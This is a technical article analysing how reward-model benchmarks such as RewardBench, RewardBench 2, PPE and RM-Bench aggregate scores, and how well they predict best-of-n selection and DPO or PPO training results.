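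One way to separate a weak model from a hard domain is to standardise the scores. For each domain, this means subtracting the average of the 21 models and dividing by their standard deviation, so that 0 is an average result and −1 is one standard deviation below it. On this scale Gemini's worst result is −2.6, in Focus, and Skywork's is −1.0, in Ties. A calculation with each rule gives:

| Rule | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Leader |
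|---|---|---|---|
| Domain mean | 79.5 | 78.4 | Gemini |
| Domain mean without Ties | 79.2 | 79.5 | Skywork |
| Sample-weighted accuracy | 80.4 | 84.4 | Skywork |
| Worst-domain score | 61.9 | 50.0 | Gemini |
| Mean standardised score | 0.04 | 0.36 | Skywork |
| Worst standardised score | −2.6 | −1.0 | Skywork |
| Mean rank among the 21 models | 11.5 | 7.8 | Skywork |

These two models are an extreme case, but other pairs also change order. Switching from the domain mean to sample-weighted accuracy reverses 43 of the 209 untied pairs among the 21 models, or about one in five. About half of these reversals involve one of the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from fifth to fourteenth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from seventh to twentieth. The top three stay the same.

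### Sampling error

A benchmark's items are a sample of all the questions its builders might have used, and another sample would give slightly different scores. An accuracy of a on n items has a standard error of √(a × (1 − a) / n). For a domain mean, the errors of the domains combine as follows:

standard error = (1/K) × √(sum over domains of a_k × (1 − a_k) / n_k)

Gemini 2.5 Pro's domain mean has a standard error of 1.1 points, again treating Ties as plain accuracy. Ties and Precise Instruction Following hold only 14% of the items but contribute two thirds of the variance of that mean. Gemini's score has a standard error of 3.9 points on Ties and 3.8 on Precise Instruction Following, compared with 1.8 on Focus. If the same 1,865 items were spread evenly over the six domains, the standard error of the domain mean would be 0.9 points.

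Skywork's domain mean has a standard error of 1.2 points. If the two models' errors were independent, the difference between their means would have a standard error of √(1.1² + 1.2²), or about 1.6 points, which is larger than Gemini's lead of 1.1 points.

But the errors aren't independent, because both models judge the same items. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes little. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking only at the items on which exactly one model is right. Let u be the share of items that only model A gets right and v the share that only model B gets right. The difference in accuracy is u − v, and its standard error is

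√((u + v − (u − v)²) / n)

If two models each get 80% of 500 items right and their errors are independent, they would disagree on about 32% of the items, and the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 2.5 points. If they disagree on only 10% of the items, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. A paired comparison can therefore detect a smaller gap between two reward models when they tend to get the same items right.

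A paired comparison needs each model's result on each item. Lambert and colleagues released these for the first RewardBench, but a table of domain scores doesn't include them. Still, if Gemini leads by 11.9 points in a domain, the two models must disagree on at least 11.9% of its items. Even with this minimum disagreement in every domain, the difference between their domain means has a standard error of 0.8 points. Gemini's lead is less than one and a half times that, so it could easily be due to chance. Malik and colleagues also tried two prompting methods on each generative model and reported the better result, which gives Gemini a slight advantage over a reward model with a single result.

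Skywork's 4.0-point lead in sample-weighted accuracy is much more certain, with a standard error of about 1.2 points even without pairing. Skywork is therefore clearly ahead on this mix of items under sample weighting, but the results under the other rule are too uncertain to separate the models.

### Does the weakest category matter most?

All these rules assume some view of which errors matter. Frick and colleagues instead looked for the rule that best predicts results after training. They trained nine language models with DPO, each on the preferences of a different reward model, and measured how much people liked each one. They then took the reward models' scores in six categories of the PPE human votes: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, code, mathematics, and pairs of similar answers.

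Frick and colleagues standardised the scores in each category, then summarised each reward model by a quantile of its six scores, where 0 is its worst category, 0.5 is the median and 1 is its best. For nearly every metric they tried, lower quantiles correlated better with the human ratings of the trained models. For accuracy, the Pearson correlation peaked at 0.80, at a low quantile. The researchers suggest that a reward model has to be robust in every domain, because the language model can exploit a weakness in any of them during training.

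Their published accuracies allow a check. With scores standardised across the nine reward models, the correlations with the human ratings are:

| Summary of the category scores | Six categories of human votes | Five correctness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Second worst | 0.79 | – |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Best | 0.61 | – |

The results in the first column fit the pattern, although the advantage over the mean is small for a sample of nine. The categories are also poorly suited to finding weak domains, because they overlap (a prompt can be both hard and about code) and each reward model does about equally well in all of them. Athene-RM-70B ranks first of the nine in every category and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks last, so a model's score in its worst category mostly reflects how good it is overall.

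The correctness tests are more informative because the reward models have real weaknesses there. On these tests, the worst domain score predicts the results less well than the mean does, whereas it should predict them at least as well if training exploited any weak domain. InternLM2-7B-Reward gets only 44% of the code comparisons right, which is worse than guessing, yet the language model trained with it came third of nine. This severe weakness in one domain did little harm to the result that Frick and colleagues measured, perhaps because the people who rated the models rarely asked for code or didn't notice the bugs.

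The training method also makes exploitation less likely. The reward model was used only to score 16 answers from the untrained policy for each of 8,000 prompts, and these scores determined the pairs for DPO. The policy could pick up errors in those pairs, but unlike in policy-gradient training, it couldn't try new answers and learn which ones the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues note that PPO may place different demands on a reward model. Their explanation may be right for PPO, but this experiment gives little support for it.

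### Averages over several benchmarks

Developers of new reward models often report one average over many benchmarks. The Skywork team, for example, takes the plain mean of seven benchmarks. Averaging across benchmarks has all the problems of averaging across domains, and some new ones.

The benchmarks have different chance levels. A score of 70 is 20 points above chance on RewardBench but 45 points above chance on most of RewardBench 2. A common correction is (score − chance) / (100 − chance), which gives 0.40 and 0.60 respectively. This correction is harder to apply to JudgeBench, because its chance level depends on the type of reward model.

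The benchmarks also differ in how widely their scores spread. In the Skywork team's main table, ten models outside the team's own new series have results on all seven benchmarks. Their scores have a standard deviation of 6.3 points on RewardBench 2 and 2.4 on PPE correctness. An improvement of one standard deviation on RewardBench 2 therefore raises the plain average 2.6 times as much as the same improvement on PPE correctness, even though the average gives both benchmarks equal weight.

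Standardising each benchmark removes both differences. Another option is to rank the models on each benchmark and average the ranks. These are the top six of the ten by plain average, with their place under each rule in brackets:

| Model | Plain average | Mean standardised score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 73.8 (1) | 1.02 (1) | 2.1 (1) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 71.6 (2) | 0.35 (3) | 4.1 (2) |
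| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 71.2 (3) | 0.19 (6) | 5.0 (5) |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 71.0 (4) | 0.21 (5) | 5.0 (5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8 (5) | 0.47 (2) | 4.3 (3) |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 (6) | 0.26 (4) | 4.6 (4) |

INF-ORM wins under every averaging rule, but Claude comes second, third or fifth depending on the rule. Claude ranks last of the ten models on RewardBench and ninth on RewardBench 2, but first or second on four of the other five benchmarks. Since the two versions of RewardBench rank models almost identically, an average that includes both counts much the same weakness twice. Leaving out the older version moves Claude from fifth to second in the plain average.

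Standardising scores stretches the small differences on a saturated benchmark until they count as much as the large differences on a harder one, even if the small differences are mostly noise. Averaging ranks gives a lead of 0.1 points the same weight as a lead of ten. Both methods also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Adding the eight new Skywork models to the ten triples the standard deviation of PPE correctness but hardly changes that of RewardBench. Claude's strong result on PPE correctness then counts for less, and Nemotron-70B overtakes Claude in the mean standardised score, although neither model's results have changed.

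## Does a higher score mean better best-of-n answers?

Best-of-n is the easiest use of a reward model to test because it doesn't require training a policy. But even in best-of-n, a reward model with higher pairwise accuracy can select worse answers. Suppose a policy writes four answers to every prompt and exactly one is right. Reward model A always ranks the right answer second. Its pairwise accuracy is 67%, because it ranks the right answer above two of the three wrong ones, but it never selects it. Reward model B ranks the right answer first on half the prompts and last on the other half. Its pairwise accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, but it selects the right answer half the time, twice as often as a random choice would.

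The two measures differ because pairwise accuracy counts every comparison, while best-of-n depends only on which answer gets the highest score. A would score 0% and B 50% on a benchmark with one right answer and three wrong ones per item, as in most of RewardBench 2.

Real reward models rarely behave as oddly as A. Frick and colleagues report both AUC and best-of-n results for 14 reward models on the same answers. AUC is a pairwise kind of measure, roughly the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one. Its Spearman correlation with the share of right picks out of 32 answers is 0.96, calculated from the paper's averages. So the item format matters little when the benchmark and the application use the same answers. In practice they use different prompts and policies, and a benchmark has to predict results despite these differences.

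### From RM-Bench's check to 113 reward models

Liu and colleagues ran an early check of this kind for RM-Bench in 2024. They had reward models choose among answers that tulu-2-13b, an open language model from 2023, wrote to problems from HumanEval (code) and MATH. They compared the chosen answers with greedy decoding, in which the language model writes one answer by always taking the most likely next token. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores brought larger improvements over greedy decoding on both test sets. But RM-Bench draws its maths and code prompts from the same pools of problems.

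Malik and colleagues avoided this overlap by comparing the prompts of RewardBench 2 with twenty widely used test sets. Their experiment was also much larger, with 113 reward models and seven tasks:

- GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics)
- HumanEval+ (code)
- BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles)
- IFEval (instructions that a program can check)
- PopQA (factual questions, many of them obscure)
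- AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat)

For each prompt, the team sampled 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Tulu trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Every reward model scored the same 16 answers, and the team calculated each task's result as if Tulu had given only the highest-scoring answer. Using the same answers saves compute and makes the comparison fair, since no reward model gets a better set of samples by chance.

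The average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven tasks. Of the six domains, Factuality correlated best with these results. Malik and colleagues suggest that spotting false statements helps with many kinds of task. The Math domain was an especially good predictor for GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+, so it is more useful than the overall score for choosing a reward model for mathematics or code. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, and the team points out that none of the seven tasks directly tests the skills these two domains measure.

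IFEval and PopQA correlated less with RewardBench 2 than the other tasks did. The team explains this by noting that they also correlated less with the other tasks. A reward model that picks good maths solutions tends to pick good code too, but its skill at maths is a weaker guide to whether it notices a broken formatting rule. An overall score can't predict a skill well if that skill varies independently of the rest. PopQA may have a further problem. If an 8-billion-parameter policy doesn't know an obscure fact, all 16 answers will probably be wrong, leaving no correct answer for even a perfect reward model to pick.

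The wide range of scores among the 113 reward models may have raised the correlation of 0.87. For the 17 reward models of the earlier sections, RewardBench 2 scores and individual best-of-n averages have a Pearson correlation of 0.91, which falls to 0.65 without the three models trained on flipped labels. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lead on both measures, although they did poorly in PPO training. But two models trained only on Skywork's preference data score 67.1 and 65.8 on RewardBench 2 and 50.0 and 49.2 at best-of-n, while a model with a lower RewardBench 2 score of 55.5 does better at best-of-n, with 51.5.

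The same data show how well the other benchmarks predict best-of-n. These are Spearman correlations with the best-of-n average, calculated for the 14 properly trained models and for the nine closely related ones among them:

| Benchmark | 14 models | Nine related models |
|---|---|---|
| PPE human preference | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| PPE correctness | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| RM-Bench | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
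| RewardBench | 0.56 | 0.77 |

All the correlations are positive, so a higher score on any of these benchmarks tends to mean better picks. The order of the benchmarks is much less certain. RewardBench is last in one column and second in the other, and the samples are too small to distinguish correlations of 0.6 and 0.8. It is still surprising that the human votes come first in both columns, since they agreed least with RewardBench 2 and most of the seven tasks have answers that are either right or wrong.

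### Strong policies leave less to choose from

Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They also tried the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but found them too good for the experiment. More of the 16 answers from these models were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. Results on the different tasks correlated strongly when the policy was weak, but did not correlate when it was one of the stronger models.

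A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each answer to a prompt is right with probability p, independently of the others. A random pick is right with probability p, and a perfect reward model finds a right answer among 16 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16. The difference is the most that any reward model can contribute:

| Chance that one answer is right | Random pick | Perfect pick from 16 | Room for improvement |
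|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 14 points |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 71 points |
| 30% | 30% | over 99% | 70 points |
| 90% | 90% | nearly 100% | 10 points |
| 99% | 99% | nearly 100% | 1 point |

Reward models can differ most on tasks that the policy sometimes gets right. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), a paper on scoring the steps of mathematical reasoning, reports the same effect in a comparison of two policies. With MetaMath-Mistral-7B, the weaker policy, best-of-n results kept improving as n grew, with every reward model. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they levelled off at a small n because the first few answers usually included a correct one.

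A strong policy's errors may also be harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested language models as verifiers, which judge whether an answer is correct. In mathematics, verification helped weak to medium policies most. Verifiers caught a high share of these policies' errors and still accepted most of their right answers. Strong verifiers had less of an advantage over weak ones when the policy was strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard.

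This limits how far the 0.87 applies to today's models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 2024, was already too strong for these seven tasks, and current models are far stronger. A developer who uses best-of-n with a current model on school mathematics will see little difference between a good reward model and a mediocre one, whatever their benchmark scores.

Differences between selectors reappear on harder tasks. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) examines how well language models select among their own answers. On problems from HMMT 2025, a difficult student mathematics competition, the selected answers were still much less accurate than a perfect selection would have been. With 128 answers per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model by OpenAI, one selection method beat another by 8 percentage points. A better selector would therefore still be valuable there, but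 RewardBench 2 might not be able to identify it. The benchmark's Math domain runs from middle-school to college questions, with answers by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 0.87 comes from Tulu's even weaker answers.

Self-consistency is an alternative to best-of-n that needs no reward model. The policy answers the same question several times, and the most common answer is chosen. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared this with selection by a verifier on questions about videos. On the MLVU-Test set, the verifier scored 0.8 points higher, which could have been chance. On VRBench, where self-consistency already reached 91%, the verifier scored 3.3 points lower. Room for improvement alone didn't predict where selection would help, because the result also depended heavily on the verifier. A reward model can therefore beat other reward models on a benchmark and at best-of-n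 and still not be worth running, at least on questions with short answers that can be counted.

### When more answers make the pick worse

Malik and colleagues fixed n at 16, while Frick and colleagues varied it and called it K. For every K from 1 to 32, they drew random sets of K answers from PPE's 32 answers to each prompt. The reward model picked one answer from each set, and they recorded how often the pick was right. Plotting this share against K gives a best-of-K curve. The curve starts at the policy's own accuracy, because at K = 1 each set has only one answer. For a perfect reward model, it would climb to 100%, because every prompt has at least one right answer among the 32.

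Actual curves end far below that. Athene-RM-70B, the best of the 14 reward models, picks a right answer from all 32 answers on 64% of prompts, averaged over the four policies. Many curves also rise and then fall, which means the reward model picks worse answers when it has more to choose from.

A rare weakness is enough to cause this. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers have a flaw that a reward model scores as high quality. A set of four answers will include at least one of these 8% of the time, and a set of 32 will include at least one 48% of the time. When a set includes one, the reward model will pick it. A benchmark with four answers per item would mostly miss the problem.

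The falls are most visible on MBPP-Plus, the code test. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favours long answers, ranks the right program higher in only 31% of pairs there, so it should score best when it has only one answer to pick from. Its best score is 0.57. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, InternLM2-7B-Reward and two smaller reward models also have best scores of 0.56 to 0.57, so none of them seems ever to have done clearly better at code than a random pick.

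Frick and colleagues also report the peak of the curve and its end at K = 32 for each policy, averaged over the five tests. Some of the results, in percent:

| Reward model | Llama-3-8B answers: peak | at K = 32 | Claude 3 Haiku answers: peak | at K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.9 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61.0 | 58.3 | 56.5 | 48.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60.8 | 58.1 | 56.5 | 46.2 |
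| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 54.2 | 50.2 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| Starling-RM-7B-Alpha | 50.8 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |

The peak score can never be lower than the final score, so a gap of two or three points may be noise, but a gap of ten points isn't. A developer who used InternLM2-7B to choose among 32 answers by Claude 3 Haiku would pay for extra answers and get worse results than with a smaller number. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still describes this rise and fall as a common trend in best-of-n, and proposes a more pessimistic way of selecting answers that leaves the reward model unchanged.

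The best reward model in the table also depends on the policy. At K = 32, OffsetBias ranks tenth of the 14 on answers by Llama-3-8B and second on answers by Haiku, while InternLM2-7B goes from third to tenth. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.55. Nemotron beats OffsetBias by 8 points with one policy and loses by 11 with the other. Chance can't explain a reversal of this size, because each policy has its own sample of about 640 prompts and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If a benchmark gives each reward model a single score, its ranking of this pair has to be wrong for one of the two policies.

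### A benchmark for counselling

General benchmarks may predict less well in a specialised field. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRMB* for cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking therapy. (This Zhou is not the Zhou of RMB.) Their benchmark uses 118 counselling cases of six sessions each. The preferred answer is always the counsellor's original reply, and the rejected answers come from language models instructed to include a subtle fault, such as judging the client or not listening. Three licensed therapists checked 200 pairs, and their majority vote matched the benchmark's label in 96% of them.

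Half of the items are pairs and half are lists in which the counsellor's reply competes with four faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the team used as a judge, is a real case that resembles reward model B. It gets 78.0% of the pairs right and ranks ninth of 16, but it gets 73.4% of the lists right and ranks first. If it had an independent 78% chance of preferring the counsellor's reply to each faulty one, it would get only 37% of the lists right. So either its errors are concentrated on certain prompts, or judging is easier for it when it sees all five replies together, which reward models that score each reply separately can't do.

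For the downstream test, Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each new counselling prompt from four policies: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma3-4B-IT. Each reward model selected the reply it scored highest, and the team ranked the reward models by the quality of their selections, averaged over the four policies. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with the PRMB ranking (p ≈ 0.036) and 0.633 with the RewardBench 2 ranking (p ≈ 0.067). The team concludes that PRMB gives a more reliable signal for this kind of task.

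The difference between correlations of 0.633 and 0.700 is too small to show that one benchmark is better than the other, even though one p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the other is just above it. Both correlations are based on only nine reward models. With so few, swapping two neighbours in a benchmark's ranking is enough to raise its correlation from 0.633 to 0.700, if the two models are four places apart in the downstream ranking.

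The measure of quality is a bigger weakness. Zhou and colleagues scored each pick by its similarity to a counsellor's reply, using BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through a language model's representations of them. They acknowledge that this surface measure doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate, but consider it stable enough for comparing reward models. A reply can resemble the counsellor's wording and still miss the client's point, and a good reply may take a different approach.

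BERTScore also favours PRMB in the comparison. PRMB and BERTScore both treat a counsellor's reply as the ideal, so a reward model that gives high scores to the way counsellors write would do well on the benchmark and downstream, whether or not its picks help clients. RewardBench 2 doesn't have this advantage, and its 0.633 is perhaps more informative because a general benchmark without counselling data predicted the picks almost as well. Blind ratings of the selected replies by therapists would be a better test of both benchmarks.

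The evidence is weaker still for individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* compares three benchmarks of personal preference with best-of-n results and finds Spearman correlations of 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for the other two. These values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models, and with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant by the usual test. The paper's own benchmark scores 0.92 on NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking. But the two benchmarks with correlations of 0.09 still score 0.66 and 0.70, so a high NDCG doesn't mean that the rankings agree.

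## Does a higher score mean a better language model after training?

A reward model's mistake spoils one answer in best-of-n, but in training it changes the policy that writes all later answers. Training runs are expensive, so few teams have trained many policies that differ only in the reward model. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments. In 2024 Frick and colleagues trained nine policies with DPO and asked the public which answers were better. In 2025 Malik and colleagues trained 17 policies with PPO and gave them standard tests. In both experiments, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced policies that had hardly improved.

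### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues started every training run from the same policy, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, this policy wrote 16 answers to each of 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH. Nine reward models scored these answers, and the researchers built a separate set of DPO pairs from each reward model's scores. In each pair, the better answer was the one with the highest score, and the worse answer was the one at a randomly drawn rank. They used the same ranks for all nine reward models, so only the scores differed.

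Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained policies and three unmodified Llama models over six days in September 2024. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 for each model, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the votes into Arena scores. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

| Reward model | Arena score of the trained policy | 95% interval | RewardBench | Accuracy on PPE human votes |
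|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | – | 66.6 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | – | 64.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 87.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 89.0 | 59.1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 90.4 | 60.6 |
| *None (untrained policy)* | 1178 | 1168–1187 | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 92.5 | 62.4 |
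| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 90.2 | 61.0 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 92.0 | 59.3 |

The RewardBench scores come from the Skywork comparison by Liu and colleagues and, for Nemotron, from the Libra paper by Zhou and colleagues.

Four policies clearly improved, since their intervals lie entirely above the untrained policy's. Four others ended 2 to 6 points below the untrained policy, well within the margin of error. Their reward models probably did no harm, but they brought no improvement that voters noticed. ArmoRM's gain of 11 points is uncertain because its interval overlaps with the untrained policy's. The order of the top four is also uncertain.

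Athene-RM-70B's gain of 38 points corresponds to a win rate of about 55% against the untrained policy. By comparison, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large as the policy, scored 1228, only 50 points above the untrained policy. Longer or better formatted answers explain little of the gain. After Frick and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and formatting, Athene-RM-70B's lead was still 32 points, and the top four still had intervals entirely above the untrained policy's.

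The choice of reward model mattered, but RewardBench would have been a poor guide for choosing one. Across the seven reward models with a RewardBench score in the table, the Spearman correlation between RewardBench and Arena scores is −0.68. Training with the two Skywork models, which have the highest RewardBench scores, brought no measurable gain, while InternLM2-7B has the lowest score and came third. Frick and colleagues also report a negative correlation, and note that it concerns the top models. They had picked their candidates from reward models that did well on RewardBench, and the seven scores span only about six points. The experiment shows that RewardBench could not rank the strong reward models of 2024, but not that a reward model with a score of 60 would have done just as well.

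PPE did better. Frick and colleagues reported a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores, and found that accuracy on the human votes predicted the results better than the correctness tests did. The overall accuracies in the table give a correlation of 0.71. That figure depends heavily on the two Athene models, which take the top two places on both measures. Among the other seven models, the correlation is only 0.28.

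The human votes also had an advantage in this comparison because they, most of the training prompts and the final judgements all came from Chatbot Arena. The benchmark therefore measured the preferences of much the same public that later judged the policies. A developer with different users can't assume the benchmark would predict their preferences as well. Among the correctness tests, MATH was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.75 calculated from the published accuracies, compared with 0.16 for IFEval.

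A reward model with higher benchmark scores can still produce a worse language model. InternLM2-20B beats InternLM2-7B, from the same family, on RewardBench and on the mean of PPE's correctness tests. But the policy trained with the 20B model scored 31 points lower than the one trained with the 7B model, far more than chance would explain. The 7B model was ahead on the human votes, but by only one point.

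Frick and colleagues used each reward model's preferences to rank the 20 language models in the PPE votes, and compared these rankings with the human one. Skywork-Gemma's ranking had the highest Spearman correlation with the human ranking, 0.95, but Skywork-Gemma also had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. Its preferences reflected which language models people like overall, but DPO required choosing between answers from a single policy.

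### Seventeen reward models in PPO training

Malik and colleagues tested the 17 reward models from the earlier sections with PPO, which may require different qualities in a reward model because the policy keeps writing new answers. Each run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averages 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as mathematics, code and following instructions. The prompts came from the Tulu 3 preference data. They tried several training settings and reported the best version of the model saved during training. For comparison, Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a reward model, averages 60.3.

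| Reward model | Starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
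| 6 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
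| 13 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Model 13 has the highest RewardBench 2 score and the best best-of-n result, but PPO with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. PPO with Model 11, which was trained on flipped labels and scores below chance on RewardBench 2, produced a policy with almost the same average.

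The other benchmarks would have been no more help. These are the Spearman correlations across all 17 reward models, calculated from the published scores:

| Benchmark | With best-of-n | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.79 | −0.04 |
| RM-Bench | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| PPE human preference | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| PPE correctness | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| RewardBench | 0.73 | −0.07 |

Every benchmark ranks the reward models well by their best-of-n performance, but none ranks them well by their performance in PPO. RewardBench 2 scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with PPO performance, but this falls to 0.21 without model 12, an outlier.

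The near-zero correlations depend on which reward models the team included. Among the first twelve, which all have a Tulu starting model and Tulu preference data, the Spearman correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.44. It is positive because of the three models with flipped labels, and among the nine properly trained models it is −0.33. Models 13 to 17 have high scores but poor PPO results, which brings the overall correlation down to about zero. The overall figure therefore combines two separate effects, a plateau among the nine properly trained models and a drop among the last five.

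### The plateau

The RewardBench 2 scores of the first nine models range from 49.8 to 68.5, but after PPO their policies all score between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy comes from model 8, which has the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. Model 9 has the lowest benchmark score, but its policy beats that of model 1, which has the highest. The same nine models differ by 5.8 points at best-of-n, nearly five times as much as after PPO.

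Even the remaining 1.2 points may be mostly noise. Models 4 and 7 have the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but their PPO results differ by 0.8 points. Models 13 and 14 also match on all of these, and their results differ by 1.3 points.

Malik and colleagues interpret the plateau as a limit of the benchmark, which can roughly identify bad reward models but can't distinguish decent ones from good ones. The experiment may also have hidden some differences between reward models. Tulu 3 8B DPO reaches about the same level without any reward model, so this policy may have had no more to gain from these prompts, at least on these nine tests. Reporting the best checkpoint may also help weaker reward models, because it leaves out any later decline caused by the policy exploiting the reward model.

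There was an earlier sign of the plateau. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tulu 2 13B with four reward models of two sizes, using either one preference dataset (UltraFeedback) or a mixture:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-n | PPO, average | PPO, GSM8K | PPO, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
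| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The RewardBench scores differ by almost 19 points and the PPO averages by 1.2. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the lowest PPO average. Differences on single tests were larger. One 70B reward model gave the best result in school mathematics and the other in open-ended chat, each by about five points. The choice between decent reward models may therefore matter a lot to a developer who cares about one kind of task, even when it hardly affects the average. RewardBench's overall score wouldn't have identified the right model here either.

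The plateau doesn't extend to every reward model with correctly labelled training data. In another part of their study, Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with reward models trained on five different preference datasets, and the averages ranged from 55.9 to 62.2. The PPO prompts also changed with the dataset, so the reward models may not explain the whole difference, but it is about five times as large as the difference between the four reward models in the table.

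### Lineage and training prompts

Models 13 to 17 all score at least 65.8 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them do worse than the one trained with model 9. Malik and colleagues give two explanations. Models 13 to 15 started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so their lineage differs from that of the policy, a Tulu model. Models 16 and 17 share the policy's lineage but were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO.

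The two effects can be separated by comparing reward models trained with the same learning rate and a single pass through the data. Apart from model 12, with its flipped labels, seven of the 17 meet this condition. Their PPO results are:

| Starting model | Tulu data | Tulu and Skywork data | Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 59.5 and 60.3 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56.4 | 54.5 and 55.8 | – |

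Changing the lineage lowers the result by about 3.5 points with the Tulu data and about 5 points with the combined data. Both drops are much larger than the differences between reward models with identical settings, and amount to more than half of what PPO can achieve here. The gap remained when the team repeated the runs for the Llama-based models with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting point.

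The training prompts seem to matter less. Replacing the Tulu data with Skywork's lowers performance by about 1.4 points, hardly more than the difference between models 13 and 14. The effect is probably real, because models 16 and 17 both finish below all of the first nine. Model 16, which went through the Skywork data twice, lost more than model 17. Repetition isn't harmful in itself, since models 5 and 6 went through the Tulu data two and three times and trained good policies. Adding Skywork's data to Tulu's, as in model 2, did no harm either.

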